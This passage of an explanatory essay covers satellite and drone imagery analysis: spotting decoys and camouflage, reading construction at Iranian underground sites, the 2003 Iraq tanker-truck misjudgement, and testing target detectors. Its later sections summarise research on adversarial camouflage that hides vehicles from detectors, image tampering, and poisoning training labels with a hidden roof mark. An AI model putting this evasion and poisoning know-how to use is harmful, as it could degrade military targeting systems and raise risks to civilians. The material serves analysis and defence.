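In a thermal image, a warm engine distinguishes a vehicle that has just been driven from an ordinary decoy. By the next morning the real vehicle is cold too, so a cold object could be either. Images taken soon after sunset can help, because a decoy's thin rubber skin cools with the air within minutes, while tonnes of steel take hours. But decoy makers have known about thermal cameras for decades, and the US Army has a dummy M1 Abrams tank that imitates the real one's heat as well as its appearance. *YOLOatr* (2025), which presents a detector for thermal video, also lists problems unrelated to decoys, including cluttered scenes, motion blur and objects that block the view.

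On level ground, an object's height equals the length of its shadow multiplied by the tangent of the sun's elevation. With the sun at 40°, a tank 2.4 m high casts a shadow of about 2.9 m, or nine to ten pixels in a 30 cm image. An error of one pixel changes the calculated height by 25 cm, so the method is accurate enough to expose a flat shape painted on the ground. A painted shadow also keeps pointing the same way as the sun moves. Shadows won't expose a full-sized inflatable, because it is as tall as the real object. Two photographs from different angles also give height, since tall objects shift against the ground between them, but this method fails against the same decoys.

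Movement seems to be better evidence, though not proof, that a vehicle is real. A plywood launcher can't drive away, but the British canvas tanks could because they had jeeps inside, and in the First World War horses towed wooden tanks from place to place. Tracks in mud or sand can show where a vehicle went after it has gone, but they can also be faked or erased. The British in North Africa had a device that printed false tank tracks and wiped out real ones.

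Radar can reveal tracks too faint for a photograph. If a satellite takes two radar images from almost the same position, software can compare the echoes and detect ground that a vehicle disturbed between the two passes. Rain, wind in vegetation and ploughing also change the echoes. Both passes must use the same angle, but ICEYE recommends different angles for exposing decoys, so a commander with few satellites may have to choose between looking for tracks and checking for decoys.

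Activity around an object can also help distinguish a real launcher from a decoy. Real launchers need fuel, crews and missiles, so one that nobody has visited for three weeks is suspicious. An inflatable decoy may also be exposed in that time, because it sags quickly after a puncture. But a careful crew moves under trees or at night, and a satellite that passes overhead for a few minutes a day will miss most visits anyway. Nor do visits prove that a launcher is real, because people also have to set up and repair decoys.

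### What a second sensor is worth

Suppose a district contains 400 real launchers and 600 decoys. An optical classifier labels 90% of the real launchers and 80% of the decoys as launchers. A radar classifier then examines the objects that received this label. It labels 90% of the real launchers, 10% of the inflatable decoys and 70% of the metal decoys as launchers.

| Objects still in consideration | Real launchers | Decoys | Chance that one is real |
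|---|---|---|---|
| All launcher-like objects | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| Optical match | 360 | 480 | 43% |
| Optical and radar match, all decoys inflatable | 324 | 48 | 87% |
| Optical and radar match, all decoys metal | 324 | 336 | 49% |

The optical match has a likelihood ratio of 1.125 and raises the chance that the launcher is real by three percentage points. The radar match raises it much more when the decoys are inflatable, with a ratio of 9, but its ratio is only about 1.3 when they are metal. Only the decoys differ between the two cases; the radar, the classifier and the real launchers are the same. A second sensor helps only where the decoy doesn't imitate its evidence too, so a reviewer who reads "confirmed by radar" on a screen needs to know what the enemy's decoys are made of.

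Usually nobody knows that for certain. If half the decoys were metal and half inflatable, the final figure would be 63%. Tests don't easily establish the match rate either. If seven of ten metal decoys matched in a trial, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 35% to 93%. In the example, a rate of 35% gives a final chance of 66%, and a rate of 93% gives 42%.

A failed radar match needs the same care. The objects that matched optically but not on radar include 36 real launchers. If the decoys are inflatable, the group also contains 432 decoys, so dismissing all of it would be wrong for 8% of the objects. If the decoys are metal, it contains 144 decoys, and the error rate rises to 20%. Together, the two checks wrongly reject 76 of the 400 real launchers.

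The calculation also assumes that a decoy that passes the optical check is no more likely than any other to pass the radar check. This is probably optimistic, because a workshop that copies a target's outline carefully may also take care with the metal that radar detects. A second radar match would raise the probability that the object is real from 87% to 98% if its errors were independent of the first. But if a decoy matched because of its construction, it will match again on the next pass and the probability should hardly change, so an image from a new angle is more useful than another from the same angle.

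The example includes no civilian vehicles. Nearly every check that exposes a decoy tests whether the object is a real vehicle, so a fuel lorry or a family's truck passes those checks. A steel fuel lorry, for instance, returns a strong radar echo, has a warm engine, casts a proper shadow and drives away.

### Finding what is under the net

Camouflage is more likely to cause false negatives than false positives. Researchers train camouflaged-object detection models on pictures of objects that have nearly the same colours and texture as their backgrounds. The models usually mark the object pixel by pixel instead of drawing a box around it. They have to rely on faint evidence, such as a texture that breaks off along a line or an edge that continues behind a leaf. Many first estimate the object's rough region and then refine its boundary.

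The public image collections for this work consist largely of animals, for instance insects on bark, photographed from close by. The usual tests also have a hidden object in every picture. A model that always marks something can do quite well on them, but on a satellite scene of 3,136 tiles, nearly all empty, the same habit would bury the analysts in false alerts. *CCDNet* (2026) addresses both sides of this in infrared images, where the aim is to pick out small camouflaged targets among distractors that resemble them. The two aims pull against each other, as recall and precision usually do. (Patterns computed to mislead the model itself are a different kind of camouflage, with their own research.)

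Using a different sensor helps find hidden objects, as it helps identify decoys. ICEYE has published a radar image of a submarine under a tarpaulin in Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Dry cloth lets much of a radar pulse through, though some military nets contain conductive threads that scatter it. The company rightly calls the vessel the "probable" Rostov-on-Don, since the image shows a large hull under a cover and analysts must have identified the submarine partly from what they already knew about the port. They would know much less about a truck under a net in a wood.

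Developers can also train a detector on the nets themselves. An alert then means only that someone has covered something, and decoy makers can use nets too.

The best-known recent figure for how much camouflage reduces detection comes from the war in Ukraine. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, quotes Matviyuk of Aero Center, a Ukrainian drone developer, who says that automatic targeting captures "less than half" of targets because they are camouflaged. This is a practitioner's estimate of recall, not a test result, and it is hard to check because someone has to find the missed vehicles by other means to count them. It is still a useful warning that a commander who treats the symbols on a map as the whole enemy force could be looking at less than half of it.

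Videos of successful attacks can't correct the estimate, because armies publish their hits. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, footage suggested that Russia's Lancet-3 attack drones could hit some artillery and rocket launchers, but it didn't show them attacking camouflaged targets. In one video from January 2024, a Lancet-3 locked onto an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and struck a pile of debris. Reports of faults in its lock-on mode date from late 2023 and early 2024, so they may not apply to newer drones.

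### Signs of what lies underground

A satellite image can't show what is inside a mountain, so analysts look at what has to stay outside, such as roads, spoil heaps, power lines, guard posts and lorries, and at how these change.

To compare images from two dates, software first aligns them so that each point on the ground falls on the same pixel, then marks the differences. Many of these are irrelevant. For example, a building 10 m high casts a 5.8 m shadow when the sun is 60° above the horizon and a 17.3 m shadow when it is at 30°. At 30 cm per pixel, that moves the shadow's edge by about 38 pixels. Snow, harvested fields and changes in camera angle also create irrelevant differences. After removing them, the analyst still has to work out the purpose of the changes that remain.

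An image taken before an object was covered is often the most useful for finding it. *Recent Satellite Imagery shows the Construction of a Concrete Sarcophagus* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2026) tracks rebuilding at Taleghan 2, a former Iranian nuclear weapons development site where an Israeli strike had destroyed the building in October 2024. Construction had resumed by May 2025. Images from September to November showed a large, long metal cylinder, and by late December builders were enclosing the new facility in concrete. In a later update, the Institute for Science and International Security (2026) laid an earlier image over a new one to mark where the arch-roofed structures now stand beneath the concrete. The overlay is good evidence of where the structures are. The cylinder's purpose has to be inferred separately, because vessels of that shape have many uses.

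Burying a tunnel entrance is just as ambiguous. L'Orient Today's *Satellite images show Iran repairing and fortifying sites amid US tensions* reports that three entrances at an Iranian nuclear site disappeared under earth in February 2026. The Institute pointed out that this would dampen an air strike and slow a raid to seize any enriched uranium that "may be housed inside". The burial doesn't prove that uranium is there, since a government would also fill in the tunnels if it wanted an enemy to believe that they held uranium. Near Natanz, dump trucks and cement mixers showed that work was going on at another tunnel complex, but they are equally common at a road tunnel.

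In July 2026, President Trump named Pickaxe Mountain as a possible target. CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026) used images to judge the pace of building there. The claim that Iran had moved centrifuges, which enrich uranium, into the mountain reportedly came from Israeli intelligence. Busy construction is compatible with that claim, but it would look much the same if the halls were empty. Anyone who approves a strike on such a site should know which statements rest on images and which rest on other intelligence.

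### An airbase that satellites can only half see

Indirect evidence can be enough to locate a hidden base. In February 2023, Iran unveiled Eagle 44, an airbase dug into the Zagros mountains about 160 km from the Strait of Hormuz, but kept its location secret. Within days, Joseph Dempsey of the International Institute for Strategic Studies found it by matching the tunnel entrances in Iran's publicity pictures to satellite images, according to HotNews' *Baza aeriană subterană nu chiar atât de secretă a Iranului* (2023).

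American and possibly Israeli aircraft struck the underground Iranian air base several times in 2026. Ynet's *satellite images reveal strike on secret Iranian underground air base* relays a New York Times report of craters at the tunnel entrances, which seemed to have trapped the aircraft inside. That conclusion depends on two inferences, that the craters blocked the entrances and that there were aircraft inside. Iran had shown F-4 Phantom fighters in the tunnels in 2023, but they could have left long before the strikes.

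In October, Ellis-Jones's *Construction Of Iran's "Eagle 44" Underground Airbase Hasn't Stopped Despite War* (2026) reported new construction and cleared wreckage at the base. The images, which date from 29 September according to Libertad Digital's *Los ataques de EEUU no consiguen acabar con Águila 44* (2026), show repaired paving, a new stretch of taxiway, two destroyed support buildings and unfilled craters near the western entrances. They can't show whether the entrances are fully clear or what equipment survives behind them, according to Geekweek's *Iran nie przejmuje się Trumpem. Podziemna baza w zboczu góry odbudowana*.

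Volny's *Třikrát ji bombardovali, Írán ji znovu zprovozňuje* points out that the new taxiway belongs to a project that began before the first strike. Work on the tunnels started in 2013 and on the main runway around 2021. An analyst who compared only a March image with a September one would mistake the taxiway for a wartime repair, and therefore for a sign that Iran still has aircraft worth getting out. To avoid this error, the analyst needs a longer series of images that starts well before the event to be explained.

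Summaries can misreport even measurements that are easy to make from space, such as the length of a runway. Libertad Digital gives the runway a length of about 2.7 km and Geekweek gives it 4.3 km, although both were summarising the same report.

### The tanker trucks in Iraq

Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US intelligence agencies judged that the country was producing chemical weapons and held between 100 and 500 tonnes of them. Investigators later found no substantial stockpiles and no credible sign that production had resumed after 1991. The WMD Commission, which President Bush had asked to explain the failure, reported these findings in 2005 and began its explanation with a type of truck.

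Satellite images from 2002 showed distinctive tankers, which analysts called Samarra-type trucks, at Iraqi ammunition depots. Trucks of this type had regularly accompanied chemical shipments in the late 1980s and during the Gulf War, so analysts took their presence, together with some other signs, to mean that the depots were moving chemical weapons. They inferred from the number of shipments that the weapons had already reached the army's supply system. They concluded from this that Iraq had added to its stock within the past year, and so must have restarted production.

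Analysts identified the trucks correctly, but the trucks, like the outline of a launcher, were a poor cue because they could appear whether or not the suspected weapons were there. The commission suggested that analysts should have considered whether tankers at conventional weapons depots were carrying water or standing by in case of fire. Because the cue dated from the 1980s, analysts in 2002 also needed to make a new comparison with ordinary depots. After the war, the NGA re-examined one of the most suspicious sites, the Al Musayyib barracks, using inspections and interviews with its former commanders. It concluded that the activity there had been conventional maintenance and logistics.

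Each further inference added doubt that the final judgement didn't reflect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there was an 80% chance the trucks meant chemical weapons; if so, an 80% chance the weapons were in the supply system; and if both were true, an 80% chance Iraq had restarted production. The conclusion would have had a 51% chance of being right. The commission criticised this habit of building one assessment on another without carrying the uncertainty forward.

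Analysts also believed that the shipments were increasing from March 2002. The United States expanded its satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites that same month, and its collection of images for this purpose more than doubled over 2001 and 2002. If tankers visit a depot one day in ten, 20 images will show about two visits and 50 images about five, with no change at the depot. Analysts had no baseline for Al Musayyib because satellites hadn't regularly photographed it before. Some analysts didn't know that coverage had expanded. The commission concluded that the expansion may have accounted for some or all of the apparent increase. Someone who plotted a detector's weekly alerts without dividing by the number of images would make the same mistake.

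Analysts had little other intelligence that might have corrected their reading of the images, and much of what they had was bad. Some who doubted the chemical stockpile were reassured by reports of mobile biological weapons laboratories, which looked like separate supporting evidence. Those reports came largely from an informant code-named Curveball, and investigators later found no such laboratories. The NGA had cautioned that images alone can neither prove nor disprove a link to chemical weapons.

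The opposite error had occurred at Khamisiyah, another Iraqi depot, which US troops blew up in March 1991 without knowing that it held rockets filled with nerve agent. The CIA later reviewed its files and found that a signals-intelligence database listed the place as Khamisiyah, while the imagery database listed it as Tall al Lahm. Apparently nobody had tried to reconcile the two names. The earliest report that might have linked the depot to chemical weapons dated from July 1984, and the reviewers found it on 20 March 1997.

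## Camouflage designed to deceive the model

A net or a rubber tank can deceive a person as well as a detector. Adversarial camouflage is a pattern computed to make a model err, whether or not it also deceives people. A detector might miss a truck that an analyst sees as ordinary except for its strangely painted roof. Researchers call a pattern that covers only part of an object an adversarial patch.

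Such patterns work because a detector's score combines the responses of many filters. A pattern that shifts many of those responses slightly in the same direction can change the score greatly, even though the truck's outline stays the same.

### Hiding a target, changing its class or inventing one

An attacker may try to hide a real launcher so that the detector raises no alert. The attacker may instead try to make the detector confuse classes, labelling a launcher "truck" or a truck "launcher", or make something harmless, such as a tarpaulin on a field, look like a target. Hiding produces only false negatives, but the other two methods can produce false positives, including on civilian objects.

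Human review helps much more when camouflage makes the model report a false target than when it hides a real one. A reviewer who opens a "launcher" alert set off by a patterned tarpaulin sees the tarpaulin. But when a pattern hides a launcher from the model, the reviewer gets no alert, and nobody has time to search every tile of the scene by eye.

Recent research seems to concentrate on making models miss a vehicle or a person, which is the aim of six 2026 papers on printed decals, vehicle paint and clothing. *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also counts it as a success when the detector finds the person but labels them as something else. Its success rate combines both outcomes, so it doesn't show how often the detector mislabeled a person.

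Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) report a rare measurement of false positives from a side experiment in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. They set their software to push every pixel away from its correct label. The pattern hid no vehicles, but the share of background that the model labelled as vehicle rose from 0.2% to 0.7%. In a frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels, that is up to 4,600 extra pixels, about the area of six vehicles seen from 60 m. The pixels may have been too scattered to look like vehicles, and the pattern wasn't designed to imitate one. How well a pattern designed to create false targets could work is therefore still unknown, and it can't be inferred from the low success rates for hiding vehicles.

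### How software computes a pattern

Training adjusts a detector's filters until its labels fit the images. An attacker's software leaves the filters alone and adjusts the pattern instead. It places a pattern on the object in an image, runs the detector, calculates which small changes in colour would lower the score, makes them and repeats the process. The pattern has to work in many images, so the software minimises an average:

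$$\min_{p}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\,s(x(p,c))\,\big]+\lambda R(p)\Big)$$

Here *p* is the pattern and *c* is one combination of viewing angle, distance and kind of light. *x(p,c)* is the image of the object with the pattern under those conditions, and *s* is the detector's score for the object. 𝔼 is the average over all the conditions. *R(p)* is a penalty that grows when the pattern is hard to print or looks conspicuous, and *λ* sets the weight of that penalty. To make a truck look like a launcher, the software would raise the launcher score instead of lowering the truck score.

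A camouflage pattern with a low average detection score can still fail badly from one direction. Suppose one pattern gives a vehicle scores of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9 from four directions, and another gives it 0.45 from all four. Software that minimizes the average score will choose the first pattern, which averages 0.375. But at a detection threshold of 0.5, a drone circling the vehicle will get an alert from the fourth direction, whereas the second pattern would never trigger one. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, say this kind of averaging is partly why earlier patterns performed poorly when conditions changed. Their software looks for the conditions in which a pattern works worst and gives them extra weight.

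To use the formula, the attacker must also be able to calculate *s*, which requires a copy of the detector. Researchers call this white-box access. It is the usual assumption in these papers, but an army would try hard to keep opponents from getting its detector.

Fitting a pattern to one picture is also much easier than making one that works on every vehicle. Shrestha and colleagues tested this on 24 images with a segmentation model, which labels each pixel instead of drawing boxes. Patterns fitted to single images hid the vehicle every time and made the model stop recognising 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the patch. A single pattern for all vehicles and views hid the vehicle in 58% of the images and made the model stop recognising only 6.5% of the pixels outside the patch. When the pattern also had to be printable, these figures were 42% and 3%. A published picture in which a small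 patch makes a whole truck disappear may therefore show a pattern made for that picture alone.

The strongest digital results on overhead images have this advantage. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, use a generative image model to repaint the vehicle in each photograph. One version copies the colours next to the vehicle, and another copies something common in that type of scene, such as trees. They measured the effect with average precision, which summarises precision and recall across all thresholds and is 100% for a perfect detector.

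On aerial photographs of cars in New Zealand, at 12.5 cm per pixel, the Faster R-CNN detector normally had an average precision of 98.3%. Repainting the cars without trying to deceive the detector lowered this to 92.4% when the car matched its surroundings and 77.2% when it matched the scene. When software designed the camouflage to lower the detector's score as well, average precision fell to 18.3% and 27.5%, respectively. Most of the drop therefore came from the attack on the model rather than from ordinary blending in.

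But a crew can't repaint its truck for each photograph. In a fairer test on pictures taken from the ground, Fang and colleagues used photo-editing software to move the camouflaged vehicle, unchanged, to new backgrounds of the same type. Average precision fell from 99.5% to 38.2%, so the camouflage kept much of its effect. The test used two vehicles for each type of scene.

They also describe their camouflage as hard for people to notice, but in their main survey, participants chose which of three repainted vehicles best matched a reference area. Nobody had to find a vehicle, so the survey doesn't show that an analyst would miss one.

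### From the screen to the ground

In an early study, *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020), den Hollander and colleagues computed patches to conceal vehicles from an aerial detector, with encouraging results, though the effect weakened with distance. Shrestha and colleagues summarise two 2022 studies that tested printed patches and reached different conclusions. Du and colleagues put patches on and near cars, accounted for distance and atmospheric conditions, and reported that the attack worked in the physical world. Hartnett and colleagues at the US research institute RAND found it substantially harder to make patches work against overhead detectors than in the settings researchers had tried before, and concluded that earlier work may have overstated the threat.

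Both could be right, because success depends heavily on the view. Shrestha and colleagues tested their decals on 2,534 views of three vehicles in a simulated city. In views from nearly straight above, the printable decal hid vehicles from one segmentation model in 69% of cases at heights of 19 to 30 m, but in only 4% at 50 to 63 m. Across all heights, its success rate fell from 29% within 10° of the vertical to zero beyond 60°.

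A pattern loses detail as the camera climbs, because each pixel covers more ground and the camera averages the colours within it. In a satellite image at 30 cm per pixel, a pattern 2 m wide is fewer than seven pixels across, and any finer detail blurs into a few mixed colours. At an oblique angle, the roof also looks narrower and the vehicle's unpatterned sides come into view.

Printing also changes the colours. When Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, the printed colours were on average 46% less saturated than specified. They then computed one pattern using only colours the printer could produce and another without that limit. The printable pattern was worse at deceiving two of four detectors, as one would expect, but better at deceiving three of six ordinary segmentation models. They tested whether the printable colours helped because they were duller or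 because there were fewer of them, and the results supported neither explanation.

The simulated decals had almost no effect on the four object detectors, the models that draw boxes around vehicles. The detectors lost the vehicle in 3% to 7% of cases, compared with 1% to 5% when the decal was plain and the same size. The computed pattern never added more than 2.6 percentage points. Studies without a plain-decal control attribute to the pattern an effect that may come only from covering part of the roof.

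Four of the 2026 papers report physical tests on vehicles or models of vehicles, and their results look contradictory. In one of these papers, *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) printed patches the size of a real car.

| Study | Physical test | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woo and Lee | Printed patches on or around a full-size vehicle | YOLOv3 | Patch on the roof worked best, with a score ratio of 0.20–0.34 |
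| Shrestha and colleagues | Printed decals on two die-cast models, 21 pairs of photographs | RetinaNet | No vehicle hidden |
| Lou and colleagues | Stickers on a 1:24 toy car, about 1,200 photographs | YOLOv3 | Average precision fell from 91% to 28% |
| Fang and colleagues | 15 images projected onto 3D-printed models | Faster R-CNN | All 15 counted as hidden |

The score in Woo and Lee's test is objectness, the detector's estimate that a box contains an object. A ratio of 0.20 to 0.34 apparently means that the roof patch cut this estimate to between a fifth and a third of its normal value. In digital images, strips laid around the car worked best, reducing objectness by 86%. On the ground, the roof patch did better because it stayed visible more consistently. Shrestha and colleagues cite this paper as evidence of a large gap between digital and physical results, but it also shows that at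 least one printed patch can work. Adding simulated weather when computing the patches should have prepared them for real conditions, but it didn't necessarily improve them.

The result of zero in 21 is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true success rate were 12.1%, the simulated figure that Shrestha and colleagues use for comparison, 21 independent attempts would all fail about 7% of the time. The photographs came from only seven camera positions, so they weren't independent and the evidence is weaker still. The researchers say only that the true rate is probably below 13.3%, and estimate that settling the question would take about a hundred pairs. They left out of the count a close-up, taken from below the simulated range of heights, in which a decal did hide a vehicle. The decals had worked best against segmentation models in simulation, but the physical test couldn't properly check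 this because those models failed to outline most of the toy vehicles even without a decal.

Fang and colleagues got their perfect score by counting a vehicle in the aerial images as hidden if the model scored it below 0.948, the threshold that had worked best on their validation images. The camouflaged vehicles scored below 0.55 in one version and below 0.22 in the other. That is a large drop, but a user with a threshold of 0.5 might still have received some alerts in the first version. The researchers also computed a new edit for each photograph and projected it in a nearly dark room, which is very different from painting a truck.

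The toy-car test by Lou and colleagues is larger and covers three kinds of light. To compute the pattern, they built a three-dimensional model of the car from photographs, separating the colour of the surface from the light falling on it. They could then calculate how the same paint would look in different lighting. The pattern worked worst in low light, where the detector's average precision was 36%, against 18% in normal light. The camera was 20 to 50 cm from the toy, equivalent to about 5 to 12 m from a real car. That distance is normal for a self-driving car, the use the researchers had in mind, but very close for a drone.

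Their comparison with five older patterns shows that simulated scores can be an unreliable guide to choosing a pattern for physical use. One pattern cut YOLOv3's average precision to 37% of its normal value in simulation, but only to 91% on the toy car. Another cut it to 21% in simulation and 69% on the toy car. The pattern that did worst in simulation came second on the toy car, where it cut average precision to 36% of normal. The simulated and physical images differed in angle and weather, so these figures don't isolate the effect of printing the pattern.

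### Patterns against a model the attacker doesn't have

An attacker without a copy of the enemy's detector has to compute the pattern against a substitute. The pattern may then fail against the real detector, because two detectors can reach the same labels through different filters. Yan and colleagues computed a clothing pattern against Faster R-CNN. In digital images, it hid the wearer from that detector 93% of the time, but from YOLOv3 only 40% of the time. A pattern computed against YOLOv8 worked 67% of the time on YOLOv8 and 14% on YOLOv9, a later detector in the same family. It worked better on Mask R-CNN, at 79%, than on the detector it was made for.

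Those figures are digital, although the researchers also printed the clothes and filmed someone wearing them outdoors from a drone. The paper is about drone reconnaissance, but the software trained the pattern only on views from 2° to 18° above the horizontal, which are very different from the view of a drone directly overhead.

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes a method meant to make adversarial patterns look more like military camouflage. A Voronoi diagram divides an area into cells, each containing everything closest to one point. The software keeps a fixed set of colours and moves only the points, which gives a pattern of angular splinters. In synthetic images of people whose clothing was covered in a pattern, the detector's average precision was 0.70 with a random splinter pattern and 0.26 with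 the best adversarial pattern in the same colours. The random pattern serves as a control, which many other comparisons lack.

The software had computed the patterns against only one YOLO detector. Their effect on other detectors in the family ranged from a loss of 0.18 for the most robust to 0.51 for the least. Repainting the same splinters in different colours removed most of the effect. This could be a serious weakness in the field, where dyes fade and evening light changes every colour, but the experiment was entirely digital and the paper explicitly makes no claim about physical performance.

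Large pretrained models seem to better resist patterns computed against a different detector. In simulation, Lou and colleagues' pattern cut the average precision of YOLOv3, the detector it was computed against, from 53% to 2%. Average precision fell only from 90% to 74% on DINO, and from 94% to 67% on GLIP, which links images with text. An attacker who could test only on the older YOLOv3 would have greatly overestimated the pattern's effect on the other two models.

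Fang and colleagues' results suggest, though, that keeping a detector secret is not reliable protection. Their edits computed against Faster R-CNN also lowered the average precision of three other detectors on the aerial images from more than 95% to between 19% and 34%. Edits computed against another detector, ViTDet, lowered Faster R-CNN's average precision to 11%, compared with an average of 23% for edits computed against Faster R-CNN itself. The edits changed the whole vehicle and were different for every image, which may be why they worked so well against other detectors.

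Running two different detectors on the same image is worth trying, because a reviewer can look more closely when only one reports a vehicle. But the same camouflage pattern can fool both detectors, so their agreement doesn't guarantee that they are right.

### What armies might do instead

RAND's *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022) concluded that adversarial attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to US defence systems than academic research implies. The attacker needs to know a lot about the model and have a practical way to get the pattern in front of the camera, and there are usually cheaper and more effective ways to hide something.

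The first part of that argument is somewhat weaker now, because Fang and colleagues' edits worked on detectors that hadn't been used to compute them. The second part still seems right. A net works against every model and against human analysts too, and using it doesn't require obtaining a detector. A printed pattern would be most attractive for something too large to cover or in constant use, such as a bomber.

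Russia appears to have found a cruder way to disguise its bombers. In 2023, satellite images showed aircraft at the Engels air base with car tyres laid over their wings and bodies. Some observers thought the tyres were meant to protect the aircraft from drones. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, gave another explanation in 2024, saying that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings.

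Moore's explanation is plausible, because tyres break up the smooth outline and surface of the wing, and few training images can have shown a bomber covered in them. This would be domain shift caused on purpose, without a computed pattern or any knowledge of the detector. But there appears to be no public measurement of how much the tyres lower a detector's score, or for which models. It is also unclear what the Russians intended. They may have been more worried about missiles that compare the camera's view with a stored picture of the target, which is a different task from searching a satellite scene for aircraft.

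The closest published comparison to tyres on a bomber is perhaps the plain decals that Shrestha and colleagues used as controls, since they are also ordinary objects on top of a vehicle. Their effect depended almost entirely on the model. They made the four object detectors miss at most 5% of the vehicles, but a model that searches for a typed description, in this case "a car" or "a parked car", missed about a third. On the box truck, a plain grey square helped one model outline the vehicle in 96% of cases, because the bare roof had so little for it to recognise. The effect of tyres could likewise range from very strong to none, depending on the model.

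A proper test would run several detectors on photographs of the same aircraft with and without tyres, taken from the same angles. It would also need a third set of photographs, with other objects of the same size on the wings, to find out whether any clutter would have the same effect as tyres.

### What the defences leave uncovered

Developers can train a detector on correctly labelled images that contain adversarial patterns, so that it still classifies a truck with a patterned roof as a truck. This works best against patterns similar to those in the training set, and an opponent can compute a new one. Printing, dust and distance can change a pattern's colours, so a detector trained on digital images may be prepared for patterns that differ from what a camera records. The training can also make the detector less accurate on ordinary images, so developers need to test it on those again.

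Filtering the image before detection takes fewer resources. Fang and colleagues tried two common filters on their ground-level photographs. The better one raised Faster R-CNN's average precision from 15% to 30%, only about a fifth of the way back to the 86% it achieved without the attack. Such filters remove fine speckle but do much less against a pattern that changes the colour of the whole vehicle.

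A third defence is to look for the pattern itself. Van Etten of IQT Labs, part of In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works for US intelligence agencies, tested this in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022). He made 24 patches to hide cars, vans, trucks and buses in drone images. On average, the patches were 24% easier to detect than the vehicles they were meant to hide. Because a patch could reveal the vehicle under it, he questioned whether it should be called camouflage.

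His result is encouraging for defenders, but it applies to conspicuous patches in digital images. Shrestha and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that printable decals may be harder to find because they have less fine detail. A vehicle repainted all over to match a field has no patch to find. Detecting a patch also doesn't identify what is underneath, so an opponent who knew that patches attracted attention could waste analysts' time by putting them on decoys or setting them out with nothing underneath.

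Paint that deceives an optical detector does little to change a vehicle's radar echo or heat, so a radar or thermal sensor may still detect the vehicle. But if the optical detector raises no alert, nothing prompts anyone to collect a radar or thermal image. A second sensor therefore helps most when it searches the whole area independently. Radar and thermal sensors can have weaknesses too. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* cites earlier work on clothing that deceives thermal detectors, and metal decoys can imitate a radar echo.

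Retraining the detector after camouflage like the tyres appears is probably the most dependable response. Until it is retrained, the detector keeps missing aircraft, and it may take a while for anyone to notice because a missed aircraft leaves no record. Armies can shorten this period by regularly testing the detector on places where they know vehicles or aircraft are parked. If it suddenly finds nothing at an airbase with twenty bombers on it, something has changed. The check doesn't help with vehicles whose positions nobody knows.

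### Tampering with images and training data

An attacker can alter the image files instead of painting objects. Shrestha and colleagues describe earlier work by Bai and colleagues, who changed the pixels of remote-sensing images after capture so that a model failed on one chosen class. Accuracy on the other classes stayed within 2% of normal, which made the tampering harder to notice. This kind of attack avoids the problems of printing and distance, but the attacker has to get into the system that carries or stores the images.

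Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker plants altered images or wrong labels in the training set. For example, the attacker might add pictures of launchers with a small mark on the roof and label them "truck". The trained model would recognise ordinary launchers and do well on the usual tests, but it could miss any launcher with that mark. Armies that buy labels from commercial firms, or start from models trained on public images, have to guard against tampering in more places.

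Developers can record where each image and label came from and have a second team relabel a random sample. But if someone has planted 50 bad labels among 10,000, a sample of 200 would contain one of them on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none.

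## Testing a classifier and choosing when it may raise an alert

An evaluator measures how often the finished model is wrong by running it on images whose contents are already known from another source, such as a site visit. Relabelling a sample of training images can show whether someone has tampered with them, but it doesn't measure the model's error rate.

The evaluator first needs a written statement of what the model is for. It should be specific enough to test, such as "marks possible launchers in 30 cm optical satellite images of the northern border in winter, for analysts who review every alert", rather than just "finds launchers". A good result for that use is weak evidence of how the same model would perform on a drone, which has a different camera and no analyst. The statement should also fix the threshold and the software version, and give the number of alerts the analysts can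 review in a day.

### Building the test set

Randomly splitting one collection of images into training and test sets overstates a classifier's accuracy. Neighbouring tiles of a scene overlap, and successive frames of drone video are nearly identical, so the training set already contains much of the test set. A better test uses places, seasons and at least one sensor that are entirely absent from the training set. If the images cover six districts, the developers can train on four while the evaluator keeps the other two.

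Where the images allow it, the evaluator should change one condition at a time. For example, they could compare images of the same district with and without snow, then compare images of the snowy district from two different sensors. The Air Force trial described earlier changed three conditions together, so nobody could tell which one caused the poor results.

The US Department of Defense's rules for operational testing of AI, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), distinguish four sets of data. Developers train the model on one set and tune it on another from the same population. They share a third set with the testers, but it may come from that population too, so a high score on it shows little about how the model will perform in a new region. The testers withhold the fourth set, the independent test set, from the developers. It must share no examples with the other sets and must include some examples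 unlike the training data.

The manual allows this independent set to consist of synthetic images. That is a weakness if the same software generated both the training and test images, because both would then contain the same errors in how a launcher looks.

The test set also needs decoys, civilian lookalikes and protected sites such as hospitals, each with its own label in the answer key. The model may only have classes for "launcher", "truck" and "tank", but the key should still label an ambulance as an ambulance, so that testers can see when a false alert fell on one. Some decoys should be of a design that the developers have never seen. The lookalikes should be vehicles that people drive in the area, such as crane lorries and timber trucks.

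The Department of Defense manual requires accuracy, precision and recall, and lets each programme add its own measures. It also says that the independent test set must be "operationally representative". Its instructions don't mention decoys or civilian traffic, though a conscientious tester could read that phrase as requiring both. A programme could therefore report all three required figures without revealing how many of its false alerts involved civilians.

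### Forty launchers among ten thousand trucks

Suppose a detector searches a district that contains 40 launchers, 60 decoys and 10,000 civilian trucks.

| Object | Number in the district | Share flagged | Alerts | Share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher | 40 | 90% | 36 | 31% |
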